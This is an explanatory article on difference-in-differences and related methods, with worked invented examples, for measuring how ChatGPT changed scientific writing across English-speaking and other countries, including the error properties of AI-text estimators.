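# Difference-in-differences and triple-difference studies of how ChatGPT changed scientific writing

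## How a difference-in-differences comparison works

Difference-in-differences (DiD) is a method for estimating the effect of an event without running an experiment. It takes the change in one group and subtracts the change in another over the same period. *Difference-in-Differences Designs* (Baker, Callaway and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to Ignaz Semmelweis in the 1840s and a study by Snow in 1855, and calls DiD the most common design for estimating causal effects in the social sciences today. Researchers have since used it to study how ChatGPT, which OpenAI released to the public on 30 November 2022, changed scientific writing.

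ChatGPT reached nearly everyone on the same day, which leaves few untouched groups to compare against. Even countries without official access cannot be assumed to be untouched, because people there used the tool anyway. *Impact of ChatGPT on the writing style of condensed matter physicists* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) left out Russia, Venezuela and Asia, partly because access there was uncertain. *AI-Assisted Writing is Growing Fastest among Less Established Scientists* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) estimated the AI share of biomedical papers, meaning the fraction of a paper's sentences that a statistical model attributes to a language model. Between 2021–2022 and 2023–2024, this share rose by 0.102 in papers from China, where ChatGPT was not officially available, and by 0.035 in papers from the Netherlands.

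Comparing papers from before and after the release is also not enough, because writing was already changing. Authors' English improves with practice, and their coauthors change. In the study by Xu, Ye and colleagues, physicists' abstracts averaged 86.46 out of 100 in 2021 on the quality score of Grammarly, a commercial writing checker. They averaged 87.05 in the first eleven months of 2022 and 87.69 in the six months after the release, so nearly half of the rise came before ChatGPT was released. None of the year-to-year changes is clearly distinguishable from noise, which is another reason not to attribute the last one to ChatGPT.

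### One table, three answers

Suppose, with invented numbers, that abstracts from non-English-speaking countries averaged 80 points before ChatGPT's release and 86 after it, while abstracts from English-speaking countries averaged 88 and then 90. Suppose also, for now and contrary to fact, that only authors in non-English-speaking countries got access to it.

| Average writing score (invented) | Before | After | Change |
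|---|---|---|---|
| Non-English-speaking countries | 80 | 86 | +6 |
| English-speaking countries | 88 | 90 | +2 |
| Difference between the groups | −8 | −4 | **+4** |

A before-and-after comparison gives an effect of 6 points, which is right only if scores would not have changed without ChatGPT. Comparing the two groups after the release gives −4, which would mean that ChatGPT made writing worse. This is right only if both groups would have scored the same without ChatGPT, which is hard to believe because they were already 8 points apart before the release. The DiD estimate is the treated group's change minus the comparison group's change, or 6 − 2 = 4 points. It can be right even if the groups started at different levels and their scores would have changed anyway, provided that this change would have been the same in both groups.

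### Potential outcomes and what has to hold

Statisticians define the effect on an abstract as the difference between two potential outcomes, the score it gets in a world with ChatGPT and the score it would get in a world without it. Nobody can observe both for the same abstract, so a DiD study estimates an average effect, usually the one on the group that received the treatment. In the table, that group averages 86 with ChatGPT. To estimate what it would have averaged in the same months without ChatGPT, DiD adds the comparison group's change to the treated group's starting score, which gives 80 + 2 = 82. The estimated effect is therefore 86 − 82 = 4.

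Whether 82 is the right number depends on assumptions that *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2022) sets out for the two-group, two-period case. The central one is parallel trends, which means that without ChatGPT's release, the average outcome would have changed by the same amount in both groups. Authors in the two groups may write at very different levels, even for unmeasured reasons, as long as those reasons don't affect how fast their writing changes. The assumption would fail if, for example, translation software improved during the same months and helped only authors who work in languages other than English. The estimate would then include that benefit in ChatGPT's effect.

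Whether trends are parallel also depends on the scale of measurement. The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) illustrates this with wages and their logarithms. In an invented example, the estimated AI share would have risen from 0.02 to 0.03 in one group and from 0.04 to 0.05 in the other without ChatGPT's release. Both shares rise by one percentage point, so the trends are parallel in levels, but the first grows by half and the second by a quarter, so a DiD on logarithms would show an effect even if the release had none.

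DiD also assumes no anticipation, meaning that the release had no effect before it happened. *Refining the Notion of No Anticipation in Difference-in-Differences Studies* (2025) shows that, if parallel trends holds for a world in which nobody ever planned the treatment, the DiD equals the true effect minus the anticipation effect. Some scientists may have been using earlier language models before the release, which is more likely than that they changed their prose in early 2022 in anticipation of ChatGPT, since few had heard of it. Earlier use would affect the estimate in the same way, because part of those scientists' gain would be counted in the "before" period and subtracted.

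Finally, one group's exposure must not influence the other group's outcome. This condition can fail because scientists in different countries write papers together. In the sample of Xu, Ye and colleagues, 35 per cent of abstracts had a native English-speaking coauthor besides the first author (the study assigns native language by the country of the author's institution). An Italian first author who drafts with ChatGPT can change the wording of an American coauthor's next paper, and the American can edit the Italian's writing. If ChatGPT raises the comparison group's scores this way, the DiD subtracts part of the effect it is meant to measure.

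A little algebra shows what happens when trends are not parallel. Let N stand for the average score in non-English-speaking countries and E for that in English-speaking ones, with subscript 1 for before the release and 2 for after. Put (1) behind a symbol for the world with ChatGPT and (0) for the world without. While only the N group has access, and with no anticipation, the data give

DiD = [N₂(1) − N₁(0)] − [E₂(0) − E₁(0)].

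Now add and subtract N₂(0), the score that nobody can observe, and rearrange:

DiD = [N₂(1) − N₂(0)] + {[N₂(0) − N₁(0)] − [E₂(0) − E₁(0)]}.

The part in square brackets is the effect of ChatGPT on the N group. The part in curly brackets is the difference between the two underlying trends, which the parallel trends assumption sets to zero. If it is not zero, the estimate "conflates treatment effects with differential trends" (*Extensions for Inference in Difference-in-Differences with Few Treated Clusters*, 2023). Suppose scores would have risen by 3 points in non-English-speaking countries and by 2 in the comparison group even without ChatGPT. Then the DiD of 4 consists of a real effect of 3 and a trend gap of 1, but the two cannot be told apart from the four numbers alone. Researchers look for such gaps in the years before the release, though parallel trends up to November 2022 cannot prove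 that the trends would have stayed parallel afterwards.

### The same comparison as a regression

Published studies rarely subtract four averages by hand. They fit a regression, which in its plainest form is

score = α + θ · Group + ζ · Post + β · (Group × Post) + error,

where Group is 1 for papers from non-English-speaking countries and Post is 1 for papers from after the release. With the invented numbers, α is 88 (the comparison group before), θ is −8 (the starting gap), ζ is 2 (the comparison group's change) and β is 4. Adding all four gives 86, the remaining cell of the table. The coefficient β on the interaction, the product of Group and Post, is the DiD.

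Researchers can choose which group to code as 1, and the choice affects how to interpret the coefficients. If Group marked English-speaking countries instead, α would be 80, θ would be 8, ζ would be 6 and β would be −4. Liu and colleagues also code English-speaking countries as 1, so their main finding, that the estimated AI share rose by about 0.02 more in non-English-speaking countries, appears as a negative coefficient.

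A regression also yields standard errors, whose size depends on which observations' errors the researcher allows to be correlated. It can include other variables too. Liu and colleagues control for the logarithms of each paper's number of authors, references and sentences. They then add fixed effects for journals and subfields. A fixed effect is a separate constant for each unit, such as a journal. With journal fixed effects, the regression compares papers with others in the same journal.

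Journal fixed effects matter when papers move between journals. Suppose that before ChatGPT's release, authors from non-English-speaking countries publish equally in two journals, one whose abstracts score 90 and one whose abstracts score 80. Their average is 85. If three quarters of their papers appear in the higher-scoring journal after the release, their average rises to 87.5, even though nobody in either journal writes differently. Journal fixed effects remove this increase. That may not always be appropriate, because if ChatGPT is what got those authors into the higher-scoring journal, the increase is part of its effect.

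Author fixed effects compare each scientist's writing with the same scientist's writing in other years. Xu, Ye and colleagues averaged the abstract scores of 501 first authors by year, which left 1,331 author-years, and gave every author and every year its own constant. The author constants absorb the Group term, because no author in these data changes group, and the year constants absorb the Post term, so only the interaction remains. Roth and colleagues note that with two periods and every author present in both, such a regression gives exactly the same result as the simple subtraction. Here, average scores rose by 1.47 points among authors in non-English-speaking countries and by 0.35 among the others, a difference of 1.12. The regression without controls gives 1.05, probably because not every author published every year.

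Author fixed effects remove constant traits, such as an author's consistently weak English, but not anything that changes over time at a different pace in the two groups. If authors in one group were improving faster than those in the other, β would include that difference.

### New papers each year, or the same authors

The physicists' data are a panel, meaning that the same people appear before and after. The main data set of Liu and colleagues is a repeated cross-section. It holds 2,059,622 papers accepted between 2021 and 2024, and each paper appears once. The regression with Group, Post and their product works just as well on it, but changes can be computed only for a group's average, not for a single paper, and that average can change because the group's membership has changed.

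Sant'Anna and Xu (2023), in *Difference-in-Differences with Compositional Changes*, point out that most DiD methods for such data implicitly require the mix of units to stay the same. Their example is a study of how Napster, the file-sharing service, affected spending on recorded music. Early internet users were younger, richer and better educated than those who came online later. Average spending among internet users therefore fell partly because the newer users' households would have spent little on music anyway, but a naive comparison counts the whole drop as Napster's effect.

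The bias could run either way for scientific papers. If ChatGPT lets people publish in English who could not before, the 2024 papers come from a wider population than the 2021 papers. Average quality could then stay flat or fall even if every individual wrote better than before. Sant'Anna and Xu offer estimators that allow the makeup of the sample to change, and a test for whether it did. If it did not, these estimators are less precise than ones that assume no change.

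Following the same authors avoids most of this but introduces a different selection effect. When Liu and colleagues restricted their analysis to scientists who published both before and after the release, they kept 198,629 first authors (25.1 per cent of those active in 2021–2022) and 233,520 corresponding authors (40.7 per cent). The first authors who dropped out were presumably the less prolific ones and those who left research, so the result describes only scientists who kept publishing.

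### When both groups have ChatGPT

The comparison group, authors in English-speaking countries, also used AI. Liu and colleagues found that the estimated AI share of papers from these countries rose from 0.057 to 0.171 between 2021 and 2024, while in non-English-speaking countries it rose from 0.038 to 0.193.

Shahn and Hatfield (2024), in *Generalizing Difference-in-Differences to Non-Canonical Settings*, work through this case, in which no one has the treatment in the first period and everyone has it in the second. In the notation used above, the observed score in English-speaking countries after the release is now E₂(1) instead of E₂(0), so

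DiD = [N₂(1) − N₁(0)] − [E₂(1) − E₁(0)].

Subtract each group's underlying trend from its own change. Under parallel trends the two trends are equal, so this leaves the total as it was:

DiD = [N₂(1) − N₂(0)] − [E₂(1) − E₂(0)].

The coefficient is now the effect on one group minus the effect on the other, or the differential effect. *Subgroup Difference in Differences to Identify Effect Modification Without a Control Group* (2023) shows that a study can recover this quantity even when it cannot recover the effect on either group. But the differential effect is not the effect of ChatGPT. Ordinarily the comparison group's change reveals the underlying trend, but here neither group's trend is visible, so many combinations of trends and effects fit the same four averages. In each row below, the scores rise by 6 and 2 points, as in the first table.

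| Change without ChatGPT, both groups | Effect, non-English-speaking | Effect, English-speaking | DiD |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | +4 | 0 | 4 |
| 0 | +6 | +2 | 4 |
| −1 | +7 | +3 | 4 |
| +7 | −1 | −5 | 4 |

The last row is far-fetched, but it shows that a positive coefficient doesn't guarantee a positive effect. A coefficient of zero is just as ambiguous. If scores would have risen by 2 points anyway and ChatGPT adds 5 points in both groups, abstracts from non-English-speaking countries go from 80 to 87 and those from English-speaking countries go from 88 to 95. Both changes are 7, so the DiD is 0 even though ChatGPT raised scores by 5 points in each group.

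Shahn and Hatfield re-examined a study that compared childhood immunisation in countries with high and low levels of universal health coverage before and after the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. The study reported a difference of 1.14 percentage points (95 per cent interval 0.39 to 1.90). With the pandemic as the treatment, this means that immunisation fell by 1.14 points less in the high-coverage countries. The figure does not measure how far immunisation fell in either group.

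The ordinary reading holds if the event had no effect on the comparison group. Xu, Zhao and Ding (2024), in *Factorial Difference-in-Differences*, call this assumption an exclusion restriction and show that textbook DiD is the special case in which it holds. Xu, Ye and colleagues rely on it when they treat native speakers as a control group, partly because those speakers' scores rose by only 0.35 points, a statistically insignificant change. This is weak support because the reported t-value of 0.50 implies a standard error of about 0.7, so the data are compatible with a rise of more than 1.5 points, larger than the 1.05 that the study credits to ChatGPT. The observed change also combines the effect with the underlying trend, so it could be small because the two offset each other. For the estimated AI share, the restriction is plainly false, since the share about tripled in English-speaking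 countries. Liu and colleagues do not claim that the restriction holds, and they warn against a causal reading of their results.

A weaker assumption still gives a range for the effect. Shahn and Hatfield show that if the effect on the comparison group lies between two limits, the effect on the other group lies between the DiD plus the lower limit and the DiD plus the upper limit. If the DiD is 4 points and the effect on English-speaking countries is between 0 and 3, the effect elsewhere is between 4 and 7. For the estimated AI share, a lower limit of zero is easy to defend, because ChatGPT can hardly have reduced the amount of machine-written text anywhere. If parallel trends hold, the 0.02 that Liu and colleagues report is therefore a lower bound on the effect in non-English-speaking countries. The true effect is probably much larger, since the share itself rose by 0.155 there. For writing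 quality, a lower limit of zero requires being sure that ChatGPT never made native speakers' abstracts worse.

The comparison so far estimates the effect of the release on a whole group, users and non-users together. One way to estimate the effect of use itself is to divide the DiD in the outcome by the DiD in the rate of use. *Fuzzy Differences-in-Differences* (2015) shows that, when use also rises in the comparison group, this ratio is right only if those who take up the treatment benefit equally in both groups. Suppose half the researchers in non-English-speaking countries adopt ChatGPT and gain 10 points each, while a quarter of those in English-speaking countries adopt it and gain 4 each. The average effects on the two groups are 5 points and 1 point, so the DiD is 4. Dividing by the 0.25 difference in use gives 16 points per user, although no user gained more than 10.

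A differential effect also doesn't explain why the groups differ. Xu, Zhao and Ding distinguish the descriptive claim that an event affected two groups differently from the causal claim that the trait defining the groups produced the difference. Their running example is China's Great Famine, in which deaths rose more in counties with little social capital. To conclude that social capital saved lives, one must rule out income, quality of government and anything else correlated with both social capital and changes in mortality. They call the assumption this requires strong and untestable. Scientists in English-speaking countries likewise differ from those elsewhere in their fields, their funding and how their universities reward publishing, as well as in their language. Liu and colleagues also infer language from where authors work, so a researcher who grew up in Chengdu and works in Chicago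 counts as English-speaking.

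## Measuring AI-assisted writing from text

Scientists seldom disclose that they used ChatGPT to write a paper. Liang, Zhang and colleagues read 200 randomly chosen computer science papers from February 2024 for *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers* (2025), and found two that disclosed using it. Researchers therefore infer AI use from the text, or study a property that AI use should change, such as readability. All of these measures contain errors, and a DiD removes only some of those errors.

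### The mixture method

Liu and colleagues estimate the AI share with a method that Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, a study of peer reviews at AI conferences. The method treats a body of text as a mixture of human and AI sentences and estimates the proportions from word frequencies, without classifying individual sentences.

The first step is to collect examples of human and AI writing. For their study of scientific papers, Liang and colleagues took human examples from 2020. They then had a language model condense each paragraph into an outline and write a new paragraph from it. The content stays roughly the same, so differences in wording mostly reflect whether a human or the model wrote the paragraph. For each word t, they calculated the fraction of human sentences that contain it, pₜ, and the fraction of AI sentences that do, qₜ.

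These fractions give the probability of any sentence x. If a person wrote it, the probability is

P(x) = ∏ pₜ (over words in x) × ∏ (1 − pₜ) (over words not in x).

The probability under AI writing, Q(x), has the same form with qₜ in place of pₜ. Multiplying the probabilities treats words as independent of each other and ignores their order, which is false but keeps the calculation manageable. If AI wrote a fraction α of the sentences, the probability of seeing x is (1 − α)P(x) + αQ(x). The estimate is the value of α between 0 and 1 that maximises the log-likelihood of all the sentences together:

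L(α) = Σ log[(1 − α)P(xᵢ) + αQ(xᵢ)].

Suppose the vocabulary has only two words. In this invented example, "crucial" appears in 10 per cent of human sentences and 50 per cent of AI sentences, and "showed" appears in 50 per cent of human sentences and 20 per cent of AI sentences. The probability that a sentence contains "crucial" but not "showed" is then 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 for a human sentence and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 for an AI sentence. The last column of the table gives the number of sentences of each type in a paper of 50 sentences.

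| The sentence contains | P(x), human | Q(x), AI | Q(x)/P(x) | Sentences in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither word | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.89 | 22 |
| "crucial" only | 0.05 | 0.40 | 8.00 | 6 |
| "showed" only | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 19 |
| both words | 0.05 | 0.10 | 2.00 | 3 |

A fully human paper would have two or three sentences with "crucial" only, and a fully AI-written one would have 20. This paper has six. Let α be the fraction of sentences that AI wrote. The log-likelihood, relative to its value at α = 0, is 1.69 at α = 0.1, 2.09 at α = 0.2 and 1.78 at α = 0.3. It is highest at α = 0.2, so the estimate is that AI wrote a fifth of the sentences.

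A shortcut confirms this. With a single word, the estimate is

α = (f − p)/(q − p),

where f is the fraction of the paper's sentences that contain the word. "Crucial" appears in 9 of the 50 sentences, or 18 per cent. That is 8 points above the human rate, and the AI rate is 40 points above it, which gives 8/40 = 0.2. "Showed" appears in 44 per cent, 6 points below the human rate out of a possible 30, which again gives 0.2. In real text the words disagree, and the likelihood weighs them against each other.

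The method estimates the total share of AI sentences but doesn't identify which ones they are. In this example, even a sentence with "crucial" has a one-in-three chance of being human. The estimate is also rough, with a standard error of about 0.12, because the paper is short and the vocabulary tiny. Real applications use the full vocabulary, but Liu and colleagues estimate a separate share for each paper from its introduction and discussion, sometimes with as few as 30 sentences. Since an estimate cannot fall below zero, chance errors in a fully human paper can only push it up, and these errors are larger in short papers. This may partly explain why longer papers have lower estimated shares in their regressions.

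### How accurate the estimates are

To test the method on papers, Liang and colleagues mixed human and AI sentences, varying the AI share from 0 to 25 per cent in steps of five percentage points, and compared the estimates with the true shares. The human sentences came from January to November 2022, at least a year after the papers that supplied the word probabilities. The error stayed below 3.5 percentage points in every field. On real abstracts from November 2022, the estimates for computer science, electrical engineering, mathematics and the Nature journals were between 2.4 and 3.4 per cent. Hardly any of that can be due to ChatGPT, so it indicates the false positive rate. By September 2024, the estimate for computer science abstracts was 22.5 per cent.

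An error of up to 3.5 points can exceed the difference of about 2 points that Liu and colleagues report between country groups. Their result may still hold, because an error that is the same in both groups and both periods cancels out in a DiD. But tests on text from all countries together cannot establish that the error is the same in each country.

The estimate also depends on how an author uses AI. When Liang and colleagues had a language model lightly proofread abstracts, the estimated share rose by only about one percentage point, so the measure largely misses authors who only have ChatGPT correct their grammar. According to Liu and colleagues, restructuring a text with AI gives an estimate of about 50 per cent, and generating it entirely with AI gives up to 97 per cent. An estimated share of 10 per cent could therefore mean that AI wrote about a tenth of the sentences or restructured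 about a fifth of them.

Liang and colleagues add that the method overestimates low shares and underestimates high ones, so it understates a rise from a low share to a high one. They also stress that the method detects patterns consistent with AI-generated text, which may not always correspond to actual use.

For their biomedical papers, Liu and colleagues used existing word probabilities from bioRxiv, a biology preprint server, and applied them to every country. Liang and colleagues had no bioRxiv introductions, so these probabilities presumably come from abstracts, whereas Liu and colleagues apply them to introductions and discussions. As a check, Liu and colleagues grouped more than 5,000 abstracts by their scores from two AI detectors, GPTKit and Smodin. Groups with higher scores also had higher estimated shares. The measures therefore agree on average, but this check would not reveal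 a shared bias towards one country's style.

### Keywords, quality scores and similarity

A simpler approach counts words that language models use unusually often. Liu and colleagues cite "delve", whose frequency in the publication database OpenAlex rose from 0.056 per cent in 2022 to 0.793 per cent in 2024. Such a rise can give a lower bound on AI use. If past trends predict a word in 2 per cent of abstracts and it appears in 12 per cent, at least 10 per cent were written with AI help, provided that nothing else made the word more common. The true figure is probably higher, because this method misses AI-assisted abstracts that don't contain the word. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) cites Kobak and colleagues, who estimated from words that appeared more often than expected that at least 13.5 per cent of biomedical abstracts in 2024 were written with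 AI help. It also cites Matsui, who compared 135 supposed AI words with a control group of words and found a meaningful rise in 103.

Keywords can also classify individual papers. In *Does Scientific Writing Converge to U.S. English?*, Filimonovic, Rutzer and colleagues (2025) began with 65 terms and kept those whose frequency within a field at least quadrupled between 2021 and 2024. They needed this filter because the original list included common words such as "while" and "significant". They counted a paper as AI-assisted if its title or abstract contained any of the remaining terms. This method still counts a scientist who has always written "delve" as an AI user, and it misses AI-written abstracts that contain none of the terms.

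Published figures for AI use range widely. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Have Thoroughly Infiltrated Scientific Publishing* reported an analysis that found signs of AI in 1 per cent of articles from 2023. Nature's *Staggering 90% of biomedical papers now show signs of AI help* (2026) put the figure at 90 per cent for biomedical papers from December 2025. Use grew quickly between those dates, but the figures also depend on how AI use is defined, since a paper can show signs of AI help even if AI wrote few of its sentences. Once 90 per cent of papers show such signs, a yes-or-no measure has little room to rise in either group. A difference-in-differences estimate could then shrink even if one group continued to increase the amount of AI text in each paper.

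Quality scores do not show who wrote a text. The Grammarly score that Xu, Ye and colleagues use is easy to compute, but its formula is proprietary, so outsiders cannot tell which changes in the prose raised it. Readability and complexity indices are more transparent because most combine simple counts, such as words per sentence and syllables per word. However, they can change for reasons other than AI, including human editing. In *Comparing human and LLM proofreading in L2 writing*, Sung, Csuros and Sung (2025) found that human and AI proofreading of the same second-language texts both raised measures based on pairs of adjacent words.

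Embedding similarity measures how close a paper is to a chosen standard. Filimonovic and colleagues used SciBERT, a language model trained on scientific text, to turn each title and abstract into a list of 768 numbers. They then computed its average similarity to the lists for papers by purely American teams in the same field and year. The scores average 0.82 with a standard deviation of 0.03, so the differences of interest are small. Similarity also depends on what a paper is about. In the life sciences it fell in 2023, which Filimonovic and colleagues attribute to the decline of research on COVID-19. If that research declined faster in one group of countries than another, the difference would appear in a DiD estimate as a change in style.

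### What measurement error does to a DiD

Let A be the true AI share in a group's papers and M the measured share, and suppose that

M = a + bA.

Here a is the false-positive level, meaning the share measured when nobody used AI, and b is the sensitivity, meaning how much M rises for each unit of A. Let the subscript n stand for non-English-speaking countries and e for English-speaking ones. If nobody used AI before the release, and Δa is the change in a group's false-positive level between the two periods, then

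measured DiD = (bₙAₙ − bₑAₑ) + (Δaₙ − Δaₑ).

The true DiD is Aₙ − Aₑ. In the invented cases below, the true share rises from 0 to 0.10 in both groups, so the true DiD is zero.

| Measurement error | Non-English-speaking | English-speaking | Measured DiD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant false positives, equal sensitivity | 0.04 → 0.14 | 0.06 → 0.16 | 0 |
| Constant false positives, sensitivity of 1 in non-English-speaking and 0.8 in English-speaking countries | 0.04 → 0.14 | 0.06 → 0.14 | 0.02 |
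| False positives rise from 0.04 to 0.06 in non-English-speaking countries, equal sensitivity | 0.04 → 0.16 | 0.06 → 0.16 | 0.02 |

False positives that stay constant over time cancel out of the DiD, even when their levels differ between groups, because each group's starting level is subtracted from its later level. If sensitivity is below 1 but equal in both groups, the DiD shrinks but keeps its sign. With a sensitivity of 0.8, a true DiD of 0.025 appears as 0.02.

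A method that is more sensitive to AI use in one group than in another can show a difference where none exists. Sensitivity could differ because the groups use AI for different tasks or use different models. For example, Chinese authors who write with a domestic model may leave different traces from those detected by a method based on ChatGPT's wording. In Liu and colleagues' regressions, the measured share rose by 0.078 in non-English-speaking countries and 0.055 in English-speaking ones. For the true rises to be equal, AI use would have to register about 30 per cent less strongly in English-speaking countries. That is a large gap, but light proofreading and restructuring differ by far more in how strongly they register, so a moderate difference in how authors use AI could produce it.

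False-positive rates that diverge between groups over time have the same effect. This could happen if people pick up AI-favoured words from the papers they read, or if topics change. Liang and colleagues also warn that a substantial change in the proportion of non-native writers could make their estimates less accurate.

Data from before the release can reveal different false-positive levels and any drift in them. They can't reveal differences in sensitivity, because b multiplies a true share of zero. Two groups can therefore have parallel measured trends until November 2022 and still yield a biased DiD estimate. To find out whether sensitivity is equal, researchers would have to run the test with known mixtures separately for each group and include the kinds of AI use common in that group.

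### One benchmark for every country

*AI evaluation may bias perceptions* (Wu and Yao, 2026) examines how much writing styles differed before language models. Wu and Yao sorted journal papers into 18 countries or groups of countries and 13 fields, and drew up to 2,000 papers from 2020 for each of the 234 combinations. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrote the abstracts. Wu and Yao computed one pooled set of word probabilities from the originals and rewrites, and a separate set for each combination. They then applied the mixture method to all papers from 2021, when the true share of AI-assisted writing was close to zero.

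With the pooled benchmark, the estimated share averaged 0.044 across combinations, with a standard deviation of 0.052. The share was about 0.09 in the United States and other English-dominant countries, and between 0 and 0.01 in countries such as Russia. It varied even more by field, averaging below 0.01 in mathematics and the physical sciences but 0.17 in economics and management and in the arts, humanities and education. When Wu and Yao shuffled the papers randomly among the combinations, the estimates clustered around 0.035, so chance does not explain the spread. With separate benchmarks, the average was about the same, but the standard deviation fell to 0.016.

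Compared with the separate benchmarks, the pooled benchmark gave relatively high estimates for 2025 papers from the United States, the United Kingdom and other English-dominant countries, and relatively low estimates for those from Russia, Brazil, Japan and Eastern Europe. Wu and Yao do not claim their own benchmarks are unbiased, but the results are a good reason not to rank countries by their estimated AI share in a single year.

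A DiD is less exposed, because it subtracts the level at which each group started. The one-word formula shows what remains. Suppose the benchmark has the rates p and q, while people in a particular group use the word at rate p′ and AI text from that group contains it at rate q′. If AI wrote a share A of the sentences, the word appears in a fraction (1 − A)p′ + Aq′ of them, and the estimate is

M = (p′ − p)/(q − p) + A(q′ − p′)/(q − p).

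The first term is the false-positive level a, and the fraction that multiplies A is the sensitivity b. In the "crucial" example, p = 0.10 and q = 0.50. If people in a group already use the word in 14 per cent of sentences, and AI text is the same everywhere (q′ = q), then a is 0.10 and b is 0.90. When the true share rises from 0 to 0.20, the measured share rises from 0.10 to 0.28. This rise of 0.18 is too small because the group's human writing was already closer to AI writing.

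More generally, b equals 1 − a whenever AI text is the same everywhere. The measured rise should then be slightly too small for papers from English-speaking countries, which exaggerates the difference in favour of non-English-speaking countries. In the data of Liu and colleagues, the measured shares in 2021 were 0.057 and 0.038, so the sensitivities would differ by 0.019. A true rise of 0.10 in both groups would produce a false DiD of about 0.002, a tenth of the reported difference. With thousands of words the formula is only a guide, and AI text may well differ between countries, since authors give the model different drafts to work from. Still, differences in human style alone are unlikely to account for the result. Subfield fixed effects do not entirely solve the problem, because subfields still differ in sensitivity.

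### Detectors and non-native writers

In 2023, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues reported that AI detectors, programs that classify a single text as written by a human or a machine, could mistake language learners' writing for AI output. Many detectors at the time treated predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people tend to use a smaller and more predictable vocabulary in a second language. OpenAI withdrew its own detector that year because of its "low rate of accuracy". Liu and colleagues cite a later test of 14 detection tools in which overall accuracy was below 80 per cent.

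The mixture method was partly a response to such failures. In the peer-review study, Liang and colleagues compared it with detectors on mixtures of known composition. Its error was 1.8 percentage points, compared with 6.2 for the best detector. Its estimates for papers from 2022 were also low, even though multilingual scholars wrote many of those papers. In the 2021 papers that Wu and Yao examined, the high false-positive levels were in English-dominant countries. The 2023 finding is therefore a poor guide to the direction of bias in studies that use the mixture method.

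A detector biased against non-native writers can overstate their AI use in any one year but understate its growth in a DiD. Suppose it wrongly flags 20 per cent of human texts by non-native writers and 5 per cent of those by native writers, and correctly flags all AI texts. If 10 per cent of authors in each group then switch to AI, the flagged share rises from 20 to 28 per cent among non-native writers and from 5 to 14.5 per cent among native writers. The DiD estimate is −1.5 percentage points, although adoption was equal, because more of the non-native writers who switched had already been flagged and so did not add to the count.

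### Whether authors avoid telltale words

Authors who know which words look like AI can delete them. A 2025 study of computer science publishing by Lepp and Smith, which Liang and colleagues discuss, found that peer reviewers now describe words like "delve" as signs that an author may not be a native English speaker. Writers anticipate this and try to remove the traces of ChatGPT. Non-native speakers would have more reason to do so, so native and non-native speakers probably don't avoid these words equally.

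Unequal avoidance of words associated with ChatGPT lowers sensitivity more in non-English-speaking countries, which makes the DiD estimate too small. Suppose the true share of AI-assisted writing rises by 0.20 in non-English-speaking countries and 0.15 in English-speaking ones, and editing lowers sensitivity to 0.7 and 0.9, respectively. The measured rises are then 0.14 and 0.135, so the difference between them shrinks from 0.05 to 0.005. The problem should grow as the words become better known, so a narrowing gap in later years could reflect more careful editing as well as more equal use.

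Keyword lists are the most vulnerable, because deleting a single word can make an AI-assisted paper look human-written. The mixture method with a full vocabulary loses less information. Wu and Yao found "additionally" and "specifically" to be much more common in AI rewrites, and few authors would think to remove these words. Researchers could test for avoidance by estimating the AI share once from notorious words and once from inconspicuous ones like these. If the two estimates diverge more in one group of countries than in the other, authors there are probably removing the notorious words more often.

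## Comparing papers from English-speaking and other countries

Liu and colleagues took their 2,059,622 papers from the open-access part of PubMed Central, the US National Library of Medicine's archive of full-text biomedical articles. They kept only English-language articles and reviews that they could match to records in OpenAlex. They dated each paper by its acceptance rather than its publication, because acceptance is closer to the time of writing. Even so, many papers accepted in early 2023 were written before ChatGPT was available.

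Liu and colleagues assigned each paper to the country where its first author works. They repeated the analysis using the last author, whom they treat as the corresponding author and who is usually the senior author in biomedicine. They left out the 2.2 per cent of papers whose first author had affiliations in both an English-speaking and a non-English-speaking country. The archive is not a random sample of biomedical research, because whether it includes a paper depends on the publisher and on open-access rules. The results also may not apply to other fields.

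### The regression and its results

The main regression has the form described earlier, with English in place of Group. It also includes controls and, in most versions, journal and subfield constants. English is 1 if the author works in an English-speaking country, and Post is 1 if the journal accepted the paper in 2023 or 2024. The table gives the main estimates, with standard errors clustered by journal in brackets.

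| | First author, controls only | First author, with journal and subfield constants | Last author, with journal and subfield constants | First author, with author constants as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.019 (0.002) | 0.017 (0.001) | 0.016 (0.001) | – |
| Post | 0.078 (0.003) | 0.078 (0.002) | 0.078 (0.002) | 0.066 (0.001) |
| English × Post | −0.023 (0.003) | −0.023 (0.003) | −0.022 (0.003) | −0.020 (0.002) |
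| Papers | 1,979,747 | 1,978,736 | 1,950,463 | 965,125 |

In the second column, the estimated AI share rose by 0.078 in papers from non-English-speaking countries and by 0.055 in papers from English-speaking countries. The gap of 0.023 has a 95 per cent interval of about 0.017 to 0.029. In a paper with 50 sentences of introduction and discussion, the gap amounts to about one more AI sentence.

Papers from English-speaking countries were 0.017 higher before ChatGPT's release and 0.006 lower afterward (0.017 − 0.023 = −0.006). About three quarters of the 0.023 gap comes from non-English-speaking countries catching up, and a quarter from their moving ahead. Comparing the two groups only in 2023 and 2024 would show almost no difference. The initial difference presumably consists of false positives, so most of the reported gap depends on the assumption that these stayed constant after the release.

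Adding journal and subfield constants leaves the gap at 0.023, although it raises the share of variance explained from 8 to 19 per cent. The gap therefore doesn't come from authors in one group moving to journals where the measured share was always higher. Paper length is also unlikely to explain the gap. The coefficient on the logarithm of the sentence count is −0.032, so papers from one group would have to double in length relative to papers from the other to change the gap by 0.022.

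Each of these constants covers all four years, so they do not adjust for AI shares that rose faster in some journals than in others. Suppose that the share rises by 0.10 for everyone who publishes in journal A and by 0.04 for everyone in journal B. If authors in non-English-speaking countries publish 70 per cent of their papers in A and the rest in B, and authors in English-speaking countries publish 30 per cent in A and the rest in B, the average rises are 0.082 and 0.058. The DiD is then 0.024, close to the 0.023 that Liu and colleagues report, even though the two groups do not differ within either journal. Separate constants for each journal before and after the release would remove this difference, and separate constants for each subfield would do the same for differences between subfields. The regression includes neither, so some of the 0.023 could reflect where people publish and what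 they work on.

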